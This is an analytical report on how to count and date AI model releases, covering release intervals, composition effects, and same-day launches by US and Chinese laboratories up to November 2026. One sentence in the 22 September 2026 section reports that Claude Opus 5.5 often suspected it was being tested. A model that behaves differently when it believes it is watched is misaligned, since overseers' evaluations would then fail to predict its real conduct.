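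Firms cannot easily manipulate compute through naming, but they often do not publish it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations and GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵, but it labels both figures speculative, meaning each could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, so it is unclear which model used more. If the estimates are right, Grok 4 used over seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and still scored lower. A compute rule also misses improvements from repeated post-training of the same base model, and it can miss strong models from firms with fewer chips. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, scored about the same as GPT-5 with roughly a seventh of the estimated compute. The broader notability rule has had a similar bias. Epoch AI dropped it when studying compute trends in China because Chinese models had been less likely to meet it.

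These problems matter more for studies of launch timing than for studies of capability trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to record-setting models and then to the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reached the same broad conclusions from both. Dropping one model barely changes a capability trend, but it removes a same-day pair of releases if the model belonged to one. A study of launch timing should therefore keep every release on its list, mark which definitions each one meets, and report results under several of them.

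### Which date to use

People who agree on which models to count may still disagree about when they came out. For OpenAI's o3, the clearest case, Epoch AI gives a publication date of 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced the model, and a version release date of 16 April 2025, 117 days later. o3 follows Google's Gemini 2.0 by nine days if dated by its announcement, but Meta's Llama 4 by eleven days if dated by its release. As with GPT-5.6, the choice of date determines which rival OpenAI appears to be responding to.

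The publication date column seems to record the date of whichever publication best documents the model, so a researcher would have to check each entry before using the two columns to measure the delay between announcement and availability. Subtracting one date from the other gives that delay for o3. But the November 2024 version of GPT-4o has a publication date of 13 May 2024, when OpenAI launched the first GPT-4o, and Kimi K2.5's publication date is six days after its version release.

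Early versions cause a similar problem. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. Borri and colleagues use the first date, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* uses the second. The later date puts the release in the same week as Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0.

Smaller discrepancies are common too. The two finance lists differ by one day on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and by two days on Grok 3. Borri and colleagues date the GPT-5.1 update to 12 November 2025 and note that models for developers followed a day later. Epoch AI uses the later date. These differences do not affect annual totals, but a one-day error can make two launches appear to fall on the same day when they did not, or hide that they did.

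Incomplete records can also make releases appear to coincide. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual, a release is dated the 15th if only its month is known and 1 July if only its year is known. These placeholders do little harm to a chart covering decades, but they would create false clusters in a count of same-day launches.

### A codebook for release dates

A codebook is a set of written rules that lets different people record the same event in the same way. The codebook below gives each model version its own row and keeps the dates separate so researchers can later choose which to use.

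| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Announcement | The day the firm first publicly names the model and describes what it can do. Rumours and hints go in a notes column. |
| First outside access | The first day that anyone outside the firm, other than hired testers, can use the model. |
| General availability | The first day that it is open to all ordinary customers, even if the firm calls it a preview. |
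| Model family | The name that related versions share, and which version is the most capable. |
| Hour and time zone | The time of the firm's post and its time zone, with a second entry in universal time. |
| Source | The firm's own page, with a saved copy in case the firm edits it. If there is none, the earliest reliable press report. |
| Frontier tests | Which definitions the model meets: flagship label, record, minimum gain, training compute. |

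Unknown values stay blank. The hour of release matters because firms in China and California often have different dates at the same moment. At 10 a.m. on Wednesday in Beijing, it is still Tuesday evening in San Francisco. A Chinese launch at that hour and an American launch twelve hours earlier would fall on different dates in both local and universal time, even though many launches that share a date are further apart. With hours recorded, a researcher can count launches within 24 hours of each other instead of comparing dates.

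It also helps if two people code the releases separately and publish how often they disagreed. They are most likely to disagree about the following three kinds of release.

OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on 7 August 2025. Each gets its own row under a shared family name, and GPT-5 is marked as the most capable. The three count as one launch because OpenAI made one decision about the date. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March 2026, and its mini and nano versions followed on 17 March. These count as two launches in one family, but only the first is a frontier release under most definitions, because GPT-5.4 mini scored 7 points lower than the main model. Counting rows in Epoch AI's ECI table would overstate the number of releases, because the table lists the same model again for different settings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, takes up at least five rows.

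GPT-5.6 Sol was initially invitation-only. Its announcement and first outside access are both dated 26 June 2026, and its general availability is dated 9 July. If a model never reaches ordinary customers, its general availability date stays blank. For example, Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician under 8 May 2026 with the label "Unreleased". It should be counted as an announcement but not as a product, and copying its announcement date into the availability column would record a launch that did not happen. Its first outside access date should also stay blank unless a source shows that people outside Google were using it.

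Gemini 2.5 Pro was released as a preview and later made final. Both finance lists date it to 25 March 2025, when Google opened an experimental version to the public. Epoch AI has a separate entry for the June version, with a publication date of 5 June and a version release date of 17 June, when Google declared the model stable. Under this codebook, general availability is 25 March, because customers could already use the model without an invitation. The June version gets its own row in the same family and counts as a frontier release only if it meets one of the tests itself. The change of label on 17 June goes in the notes. Waiting for Google to drop the word "preview" would date the launch twelve weeks late and place it next to a different set of rivals' releases.

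## Counts of the days between releases

Researchers can calculate the days between releases by subtracting consecutive dates on a list of releases. On most lists, these intervals shorten sharply after 2023, so people cite them as evidence that the race is speeding up. The size of the drop depends on which firms and models the list includes.

### Pooled intervals

Segreto puts the average pooled interval at 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026 up to mid-July. His median for 2026 is 7 days. The much wider release tracker that Keenable summarised gives shorter intervals in every year. A chart of OpenAI and Anthropic releases that circulated on X in September 2026 gives a narrower count. The chart appears in 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese article whose title begins "A new flagship every six days on average".

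| Series | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto, seven firms | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Keenable, ten firms | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Chart in 新智元, OpenAI and Anthropic only | 73 | – | – | 18 |

(All figures are average intervals in days. Keenable's figure for 2026 is 55 releases divided into the 212 days to 31 July.)

The tracker's intervals are shorter because it covers more firms and includes models of any size. Its average interval fell by about a tenth from 2025 to 2026, while Segreto's fell by more than 40 percent.

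In *Model release exhaustion*, Tunguz (2026) found no recent acceleration. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. He counted about 20 releases a month by major laboratories since November 2025, or one every day and a half, with no trend in the rate. That is about five times Segreto's rate for 2026, and most of the difference must come from which models they counted. The flat trend is harder to reconcile with Segreto's finding that the gap between releases fell from 14 days to 8 at around the same time. Both could be right if firms released about as many models as before but presented more of them as flagships.

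Stricter lists also show less acceleration in 2026. Among models that took the outright lead on one benchmark index, Keenable's average gap over the latest five records fell from 147.2 days at the end of 2024 to 15.8 a year later, then rose to 28.2 by July 2026. An average of five gaps is noisy, but the rise at least shows that releases can become more frequent while new records become less frequent. In Tunguz's data, large gains in the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, of three points or more, came about every three and a half months.

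### The effect of adding firms

Pooled intervals are shorter than any one firm's intervals because release rates add. A firm that releases every 35 days has a rate of 1/35 a day, and one that releases every 29 days has a rate of 1/29. Together they have a pooled interval of

1 / (1/35 + 1/29) ≈ 16 days,

even if neither has sped up at all. This is the composition effect.

The count in 新智元 is a real example. In the 265 days from the start of 2026 to 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic released 14 flagship models, or one every 19 days. Ten Chinese firms released at least 28, or one every nine and a half days. Together, the 42 releases average one every 6.3 days, the figure in the headline. The interval drops from 19 days to about 6 only because the count adds the Chinese firms.

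Segreto calls the pooled acceleration "largely a composition effect" and writes that eight firms releasing every one to two months would make the combined stream look daily, but they would produce a release only every four to eight days. His figures for individual firms also suggest that composition matters less than he implies. OpenAI's average interval was 103 days in 2024 and 35 in 2026, and Anthropic's was 116 and 29. The combined interval for these two firms fell from about 55 days to 16, or by 71 percent, compared with 72 percent for all seven firms.

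The seven firms' combined release rate rose from about 3.4 per 100 days to 12.5. The combined rate for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were on the list throughout, rose from 1.8 to 6.3, about half of the total increase. The other five firms account for the rest, through some mixture of new entrants and existing firms releasing more often. So composition explains why the pooled interval is so much shorter than any single firm's, but it explains at most about half of the increase in the release rate since 2024. These figures are approximate because the rates are calculated from rounded average intervals.

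### Intervals within each firm

Within-firm intervals avoid the composition effect. Segreto reports that Anthropic's average interval fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same years. OpenAI's latest fall was only a third, so Segreto's description of a clean halving each year is true only of Anthropic.

Other counts give different figures for the same firm. 新智元 puts Anthropic's average gap between releases at 46 days in the first half of 2026 and 26 days since then. Segreto's figure for the first half is 29 days. The 新智元 article illustrates the speed-up with Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. These releases are 57 and 60 days apart, so the Opus line did not speed up. If Anthropic's average fell, it was because the firm released other models in between.

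Researchers therefore have to decide whether releases from different product lines belong in one sequence. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) faced this choice in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, a study of how Reddit users reacted to new models up to December 2025. To compare posts before and after each release without much overlap between releases, they looked for each firm's shortest interval. It was 25 days for DeepSeek, 55 for Anthropic, 64 for Meta, 104 for Google and 131 for xAI. OpenAI's was only three days, between o3 and GPT-4.1, but they excluded it because the two models belonged to different lines, and used the next shortest, 46 days. Anthropic's shortest interval on their list equals its 2025 average on Segreto's list, so Segreto must have counted Anthropic releases that they did not.

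Not every firm sped up. SwiftAlerts counted each firm's releases over the preceding four quarters and found that, by June 2026, Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled to 6 and OpenAI's had more than doubled to 5. Google's rate was 4, DeepSeek's was 2, and Meta's was 0, or 1 if the list included Muse Spark. Google's rate had stayed nearly flat through 2025, but the company then released several models in the second quarter of 2026. DeepSeek did not speed up, and Meta slowed down. Segreto reports that Google's interval widened in 2026, so the two sources disagree about whether Google sped up or slowed down.

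SwiftAlerts tries to exclude point releases and still finds that Anthropic and OpenAI sped up, which is some evidence that point releases do not explain the whole change. But it applies that rule unevenly, and its counts are small. Anthropic's rate tripled from about 2 releases a year to 6. If its underlying rate had not changed and its eight releases had fallen at random across the two years, at least six would have landed in the later year about 14 percent of the time. Segreto's longer list is less affected by small counts but includes more minor models.

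*中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (财闻, 2026) relays a wider average from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which reported that US and Chinese firms had released new models every 44 days since April 2026, about a third of the earlier interval. Forty-four days is too long to be the gap between consecutive releases when all the firms are pooled, so the figure is presumably an average across individual firms or product lines. It could hide the same variation that SwiftAlerts found.

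An average of completed intervals also leaves out the time since a firm's last release. Segreto counts no frontier model from Meta after April 2025, so the time since then would not lengthen Meta's average. Yearly rates capture this time, since a firm that releases nothing in a year has a rate of zero for that year.

### How long someone waits for the next release

The average interval between releases is easy to confuse with the average wait for the next release from a randomly chosen day. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) reports the wait. The paper proposes that researchers who use a language model to classify data commit to a procedure in advance and run it on the next model to be released. Nobody can have tried that model yet, so researchers can't keep changing the prompt until they get the result they want, but they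 do have to wait for the release. For 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, released between 7 August 2025 and 27 May 2026, the mean wait was 14.5 days and the median 10.3.

One might expect the wait to be half the average interval, because a random day falls on average halfway through its interval. But a random day is also more likely to fall in a long interval than a short one. If G is the length of an interval, the chance of landing in it is proportional to G, and the average wait from within it is G/2. Weighting each wait by its chance gives

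mean wait = E[G²] / (2E[G]),

where E stands for the average over all intervals. For example, two intervals of 10 days each give a mean wait of 5 days. Intervals of 2 and 18 days have the same average, but the mean of their squares is (4 + 324) / 2 = 164, so the mean wait is 164 / 20 = 8.2 days.

The 20 release dates in the study give 19 intervals over 293 days, with an average of 15.4 days and a median of 10. The mean of the squared intervals is about 448, which gives the reported mean wait of 448 / (2 × 15.4) = 14.5 days. If the releases had been evenly spaced, the mean wait would have been 7.7 days. It was nearly twice as long because three intervals, of 43, 45 and 49 days, took up almost half of the period. The longest ran from 17 December to 4 February. Doubling the mean wait to estimate the average interval would therefore give 29 days, nearly twice the actual figure.

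The formula also gives a rough check on clustering. If releases came at random times at a steady rate, the mean wait would equal the average interval, here 15.4 days. Clusters of releases separated by long gaps would make the mean wait longer. The observed mean wait is 14.5 days, so the releases on this list were no more clustered overall than randomly timed releases would be. With only 19 intervals, though, the check could easily miss moderate clustering.

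### Time between improvements in scores

A firm can shorten its release intervals by publishing models that are no better than its earlier ones. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* excludes such releases by averaging the time between the dates when a firm's best score on a test rose. The researchers used this average to choose a three-month interval between scores in a simulation of the AI market.

The study began with 24 tests in Epoch AI's archive and dropped four, three of them because new entries arrived far faster than firms release flagship models. It used only the earlier years of data from three older tests on which the leading models had stopped improving. The results below are for the five firms that have held the top position.

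| Firm | Tests | Improvements | Median months between improvements | Average months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 | 127 | 2.57 | 4.39 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 117 | 2.88 | 3.08 |
| xAI | 8 | 23 | 3.03 | 2.94 |
| Google | 17 | 74 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Meta | 9 | 47 | 4.75 | 5.21 |

OpenAI has the shortest median interval but not the shortest average, because a few very long intervals raise its average. OpenAI and Anthropic have the shortest medians as well as the most releases, so their many releases brought frequent improvements in measured ability. But each firm's median and average cover the whole period, so they can't show whether the intervals became shorter.

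The measure also depends on which models someone tested. If nobody tests one of Meta's models, any improvement it brought goes unrecorded until someone tests a later model, and the interval looks longer. The researchers partly attribute Meta's slow result to its limited coverage. A firm can still shorten these intervals by dividing its progress into smaller steps. The same 12-point gain over a year counts as one improvement every twelve months if it comes from one annual model, but as one every two months if it comes from six models that each add 2 points.

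### Forecasts of daily releases

Segreto opens by forecasting that a new frontier model will appear every day by 2029 if the trend continues. This assumes that the pooled interval halves every year, from 8 days in 2026 to 4, 2 and then 1. But the fall from 38 days to 8 over three years is about 40 percent a year, and at that rate the interval reaches one day in 2030. Segreto also gets about 2030 when he projects each firm separately. He projects that Anthropic alone will release a model daily around 2031, and OpenAI in 2033. Google would do so in 2029 at the pace of its fastest year, or never if its interval keeps widening as it did in 2026.

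He doubts these projections with good reason. Part of the recent acceleration came from firms publishing improvements in point releases instead of saving them for an annual flagship. A firm can make that change only once, so further halving would need another cause, such as faster training or automated research.

The chart of OpenAI and Anthropic releases does not support the prediction that Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, made when he shared it. According to 新智元, he commented that, at this rate, there would be one release a day by early 2027. The gap between releases fell from 73 days to 18 over three years, or about 37 percent a year. At that rate, the two firms would reach one release a day in late 2032. Even in the wider count, which has one flagship every 6.3 days, releases would not become daily until 2029 if the interval halved every year.

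Releases are already almost daily if they are counted broadly enough. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a Nikkei count of 16 models from ten Chinese companies in September 2026, and adds at least 10 to 12 models, variants and updates from major US laboratories. The total is at least 26 to 28 in 30 days. A forecast of daily releases therefore means little unless it specifies which releases count.

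If Segreto's seven firms together released a flagship every day, each would release one a week on average. OpenAI spent more than a week looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6. A firm could still release weekly by testing several models at the same time, so a weekly pace would not show that it was testing each model less.

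## Same-day and same-week launches by US laboratories

An average interval doesn't show which firms launched close together or whether either knew the other's plans, so one has to look at individual launches. The table below lists the best-known same-day and same-week launches by the five US laboratories that have held the top position on standard tests (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI). It also includes three launches for which none of the five released another main model within a week before or after.

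| US date | Launches | Gap between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) | Same day |
| 15 February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google), Sora (OpenAI) | Same day |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 (Anthropic) | None within a week |
| 13–14 May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI), Google's I/O conference | 1 day |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | None within a week |
| 5–11 December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI, 5th), Llama 3.3 (Meta, 6th), Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google, 11th) | 1 and 5 days |
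| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | None within a week |
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic), Genie 3 (Google) | Same day |
| 17 November – 11 December 2025 | Grok 4.1 (xAI, 17th), Gemini 3 (Google, 18th), Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 24th), GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, 11th) | 1, 6 and 17 days |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Under an hour |
| 16–23 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7 days |
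| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, general availability), Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Same day |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | Hours |
| 9–18 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, 9th), Gemini 4 Carbon (Google, 10th), GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, 17th) | 1 and 7 days |

The table includes only some launches, so it can't show what share of all launches coincided. The isolated launches in it are all from 2024 and 2025. Isolated launches would be rarer in 2026 even if the firms ignored each other, because Segreto's seven firms together were releasing a flagship every 8 days by then.

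Some of these coincidences are weaker evidence of a race than they appear. On 15 February 2024, Google announced a language model that only selected developers and companies could try, and OpenAI announced a video generator that only testers and some artists could use. The three products announced on 5 August 2025 were a pair of open-weight language models, an update to Anthropic's flagship model and a system that generates interactive worlds. Few customers would have been choosing between such different products, although firms can still compete for headlines with them. OpenAI had promised an announcement every working day from 5 to 20 December 2024, so a rival's launch on any of those twelve days would coincide with one of OpenAI's announcements.

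In other cases, one of the two dates was hard to move. Google had published the date of its 2024 conference well in advance, so if either company chose its date in response to the other, it was OpenAI. Press reports attributed the timing of both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to rivalry with Google. OpenAI had less control over the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, because it was waiting for the government to finish testing the model. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* notes that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became available the same day. Meta may have chosen the date because of OpenAI, but the reverse is less likely.

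Firms can also have their own reasons to launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 after weeks of complaints that its predecessor had got worse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). A week later, Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) mentioned the Anthropic launch in its opening sentence. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) says Gemini 3 "kicked off a flurry" of launches in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 followed six days later, which was enough time to change a launch date but not to develop a model.

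### 5 February 2026

Tech Brew's *A heated rivalry* (2026) reports that on 5 February OpenAI first launched Frontier, a platform for building and managing AI agents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 a few hours later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, less than an hour after that. IBM, which has a partnership with Anthropic, also says that Anthropic released its model first, by less than an hour.

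The two firms had been quarrelling all week. On Monday, OpenAI released a desktop app for Codex, its programming agent and the main competitor to Anthropic's Claude Code. On Tuesday, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that he had hired a safety researcher from Anthropic. Anthropic then unveiled advertisements for Sunday's Super Bowl, mocking OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. Altman replied with a 421-word post that called Anthropic "authoritarian".

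Two news articles claim that Anthropic moved its launch forward to release before OpenAI. El Español's *La guerra entre ChatGPT y Claude se agrava* (2026) and ForkLog's *OpenAI Counters Anthropic with the Release of GPT-5.3 Codex* (2026) both report that the two firms had scheduled their launches for 10 a.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic launched 15 minutes early. Neither names a source for this. El Español credits the news site TechCrunch for other details of the launches, so both accounts may come from a single report.

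A VentureBeat article, reposted elsewhere as *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude*, describes OpenAI's announcement as "timed to land at the exact same moment" as Anthropic's. But it gives the day as Wednesday when it was Thursday, so it may not be reliable on timing. The 15-minute shift is plausible and fits the reported order and gap. Without a named source or a statement from either firm, it should count as a report, not as an established fact.

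Given that the two launches fell on the same day, it is also less surprising that they were so close together. *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models* (Nolan, 2026), which covered Monday's launch, is stamped 1 p.m. Eastern time (10 a.m. Pacific), so OpenAI seems to have used the same hour three days earlier. If both firms usually publish mid-morning San Francisco time, most of their same-day launches will be within an hour or two of each other.

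It is still unclear why both firms chose that Thursday. Latent Space's *OpenAI and Anthropic go to war* (2026) says that anyone who sees a coincidence is underestimating how fiercely the two firms compete. This may be right, but it uses the rivalry to explain the timing, so anyone who accepts it can't also use the timing as separate evidence of how strong the rivalry is. Both firms may also have been timing their releases to the Super Bowl. The VentureBeat article reports that both were about to run advertisements during the game, and a new model shortly beforehand would have given each something to promote.

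Both firms had been working on their models before that week. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, notes that Opus 4.6 came with a 212-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. Anthropic could not have produced a document of that length in a morning. OpenAI's staff had already used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug and evaluate the model.

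Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-5.3-Codex was available only inside Codex, not through the interface that lets other companies build it into their software. This could mean that OpenAI launched before everything was ready, or that it was being cautious. When GPT-5.5 came out in April, also without that access, OpenAI told reporters that it was still adding cybersecurity protections.

### 22 September 2026

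In mid-September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for slowing the development of the most advanced models, and OpenAI's Altman publicly supported it. About ten days later, their companies launched new models within hours of each other. An AFP story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*, reports that Anthropic launched first and OpenAI followed "shortly after". Forlini and Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) covers both launches and is stamped 2 p.m. Eastern, so both models may well have been out by 11 a.m. in San Francisco.

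Several journalists read the timing as a response or as a broken promise. Riley's (2026) headline, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*, presents OpenAI's launch as a response. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, writes, "I thought we were supposed to be slowing down the frontier." Forlini and Nolan call the timing a sign of heated rivalry, but they point out that neither launch was a major step up in capability and that the call had been to slow the most advanced models. Anthropic offered Opus 5.5 as a cheaper model with about the same performance as its existing flagship, Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Sol and Luna were cheaper models in the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched on 3 September.

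Each launch also came about when the firm's past releases would have suggested. Opus 5.5 came 60 days after Opus 5, about the same as the previous gap in the Opus line. OpenAI often releases cheaper versions of a flagship. It released GPT-5.4 mini 12 days after GPT-5.4 in March, and Sol and Luna 19 days after Astra. These patterns rest on very few launches, and OpenAI sometimes releases the cheaper models together with the flagship. Still, they make it plausible that both firms would have launched in the second half of September without any rival, though rivalry could have determined the exact day.

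The evidence that one firm reacted to the other is stronger for price, which a firm can change on the day of a launch. OpenAI priced its new models at half the promotional rate it was charging for GPT-5.6, and below Anthropic's prices for Opus 5.5. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Forlini and Nolan that the two firms were in a price war. But both were also under pressure from cheap Chinese models and from investors who wanted returns, and these pressures could have led each firm to cut prices independently.

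The launches don't show that either firm cut its testing. Anthropic said its alignment testing of Opus 5.5, which checks whether the model behaves as its designers intend, was its most rigorous to date. The company also reported that the model often suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

### 9 to 18 November 2026

The November launches spanned ten days. TecAdmin (2026), a site for programmers, dates them from the firms' own pages. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, along with Mythos 5.2, a version with fewer restrictions for vetted organisations. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and Hydrogen, a faster and cheaper model, on the 12th. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on the 17th, and Google released Neon on the 18th.

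TecAdmin writes that OpenAI "answered" its rivals with GPT-6.2. But every day in this period was within three days of one of Google's three launches, so OpenAI could hardly have launched then without appearing to answer a rival. The evidence of preparation is more informative than the launch dates, because all three top models were already working before the first of them launched.

| Model | Public release | Earlier outside sign | Notice | End of training data |
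|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | New model reported in Anthropic's code by 1 November | 8 days | June 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | Preview for cybersecurity defenders on 28 October | 13 days | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Reported in a user's Codex billing data by 1 November | 16 days | 18 May 2026 |

The two reports dated 1 November come from a 新智元 article, republished by 凤凰网 as *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026; roughly, "New OpenAI and Claude flagships exposed on the same day"). It appeared early on 2 November Beijing time. The article reported that one user's billing records attributed 19.8 percent of usage to a model called GPT-6.2 Astra, and that a "Mythos 5.5" appeared in Anthropic's code and Microsoft's catalogue. It got the Mythos version number wrong and wrongly said the public version was already open to all developers. But the input and output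 length limits it gave match those of Fable 5.2, so the leak probably concerned the same model.

Other sources agree that Anthropic had a working model in advance. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian report, says that selected partners had been using a preview of Fable 5.2 for some time before the launch. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes a demonstration in which more than 1,000 copies of the model spent eight days writing an operating system. Anthropic must have started that demonstration by 1 November.

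Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the date of Carbon's preview and Google's reasons for it, which were to collect feedback and strengthen safety measures before widening access. IBTimes Australia's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet* adds that Google had spent five weeks testing a feature that lets a team of Carbon agents work together, so Google was preparing at least part of this launch in early October.

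The last column of the table shows that the training data for GPT-6.2 Astra ended six months before its launch, and the data for Fable 5.2 ended about five months before its launch. OpenAI therefore did not train GPT-6.2 Astra in response to Fable 5.2 or Carbon, though it may have adjusted the model's later training or launch date after hearing about them.

OpenAI responded to Fable 5.2 in how it presented its own model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. Fable 5.2 had been public for only eight days, so OpenAI must have obtained those results quickly or through earlier access. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) notes that the comparison leaves out nine tasks on which Anthropic's system had switched to a substitute model.

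OpenAI may also have been responding to Anthropic's prices. On 9 November, Anthropic cut its flagship's price from $10 to $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and from $50 to $40 per million tokens of output. Eight days later, OpenAI made the same cuts to its flagship from the same starting prices. Both firms' costs were falling, so they might have chosen a round 20 percent cut independently. Still, the matching prices are probably better evidence of a reaction than the eight-day gap between launches, because many pairs of launches fall that close together.

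### Moving a date without speeding up development

A launch date depends on when the model is ready and how long the firm then holds it. Once the model is ready, a rival's launch can change only the holding time.

Suppose a firm launches a model on 21 September, finishes the next on 1 November and plans to launch it on 20 November. A rival launches on 9 November, and the firm responds with a counter-launch on 12 November, eight days earlier than planned. Its researchers started on the following model on 1 November and need 60 days, so that model will be ready on 31 December regardless of when the previous one launched. If the firm holds it for the usual 19 days, it will come out on 19 January.

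| | September to November launch | November to January launch |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 60 days | 60 days |
| Launch moved forward 8 days | 52 days | 68 days |
| Development also 10 days faster | 52 days | 58 days |

Moving the launch shortens one interval and lengthens the next by the same amount, so the average stays at 60 days. If the firm also finishes the later model in 50 days instead of 60, the average falls to 55. To tell whether a counter-launch coincided with faster development, a researcher should therefore also look at the firm's next few launches. In practice the comparison would be noisy, since firms don't keep to such regular schedules.

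A firm can bring a launch forward only by its holding time, which is how long it keeps a model after it is ready. In November 2026 the holding time was at least one to two weeks for the three top models, if a model counts as ready once people outside the firm have working versions. It can be longer, as in April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies while it sold the weaker Opus 4.7 to everyone.

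Whether using up this time is harmful depends on what the firm was doing with it. In February, Anthropic would have lost nothing important by launching 15 minutes early. But Google was using Carbon's 13-day preview to improve its safeguards. Launching on 1 November to get ahead of Anthropic would have cut the preview by nine days without speeding up the model's development.

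## Launches by Chinese laboratories around DeepSeek and Lunar New Year

Chinese laboratories also launch models close together, and in both 2025 and 2026 they did so around Lunar New Year. DeepSeek, a start-up from Hangzhou, became famous during the 2025 holiday, and its rivals expected it to release another major model around the holiday in 2026. Either the holiday or DeepSeek, or both, could therefore have caused the clusters. The table lists the main launches, with three from April 2026 for comparison.

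| Date | Launches | Distance from New Year's Day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1; Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot) | 9 days before |
| 29 January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max (Alibaba) | Same day |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 21 days before |
| 11 February 2026 | GLM-5 (Zhipu); M2.5 (MiniMax) | 6 days before |
| 12 February 2026 | Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | 5 days before |
| 16 February 2026 | Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | 1 day before |
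| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot); Qwen 3.6 Max preview (Alibaba) | 62 days after |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 66 days after |

### January 2025

On 20 January, DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 and made it available, claiming that it performed on par with OpenAI's o1. The announcement gives no reason for the date. Zheng (2025) reports in *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1* that Moonshot launched Kimi k1.5 just over an hour later and also claimed to have caught up with o1. ByteDance also launched a voice model that day, and MiniMax added audio to its video generator.

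Moonshot released k1.5 with its first technical report on training, which it could not have written in an hour, so the model must already have been almost ready to launch. The release of R1 may have determined the exact timing, but the two launches could also have fallen on the same day because of a shared deadline. If five firms each launched one model in the last ten working days before the holiday, and each picked its day independently, the expected number of same-day pairs would be 1, because there are ten pairs of firms and each has a 1 in 10 chance of matching. If the five launches were spread over 250 working days, the expected number would be 0.04.

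ByteDance upgraded its main language model a few days after DeepSeek released R1. Digital Pakistan attributes the upgrade to DeepSeek's success, but ByteDance could not have trained a better model in that time, so DeepSeek affected at most the timing of the release.

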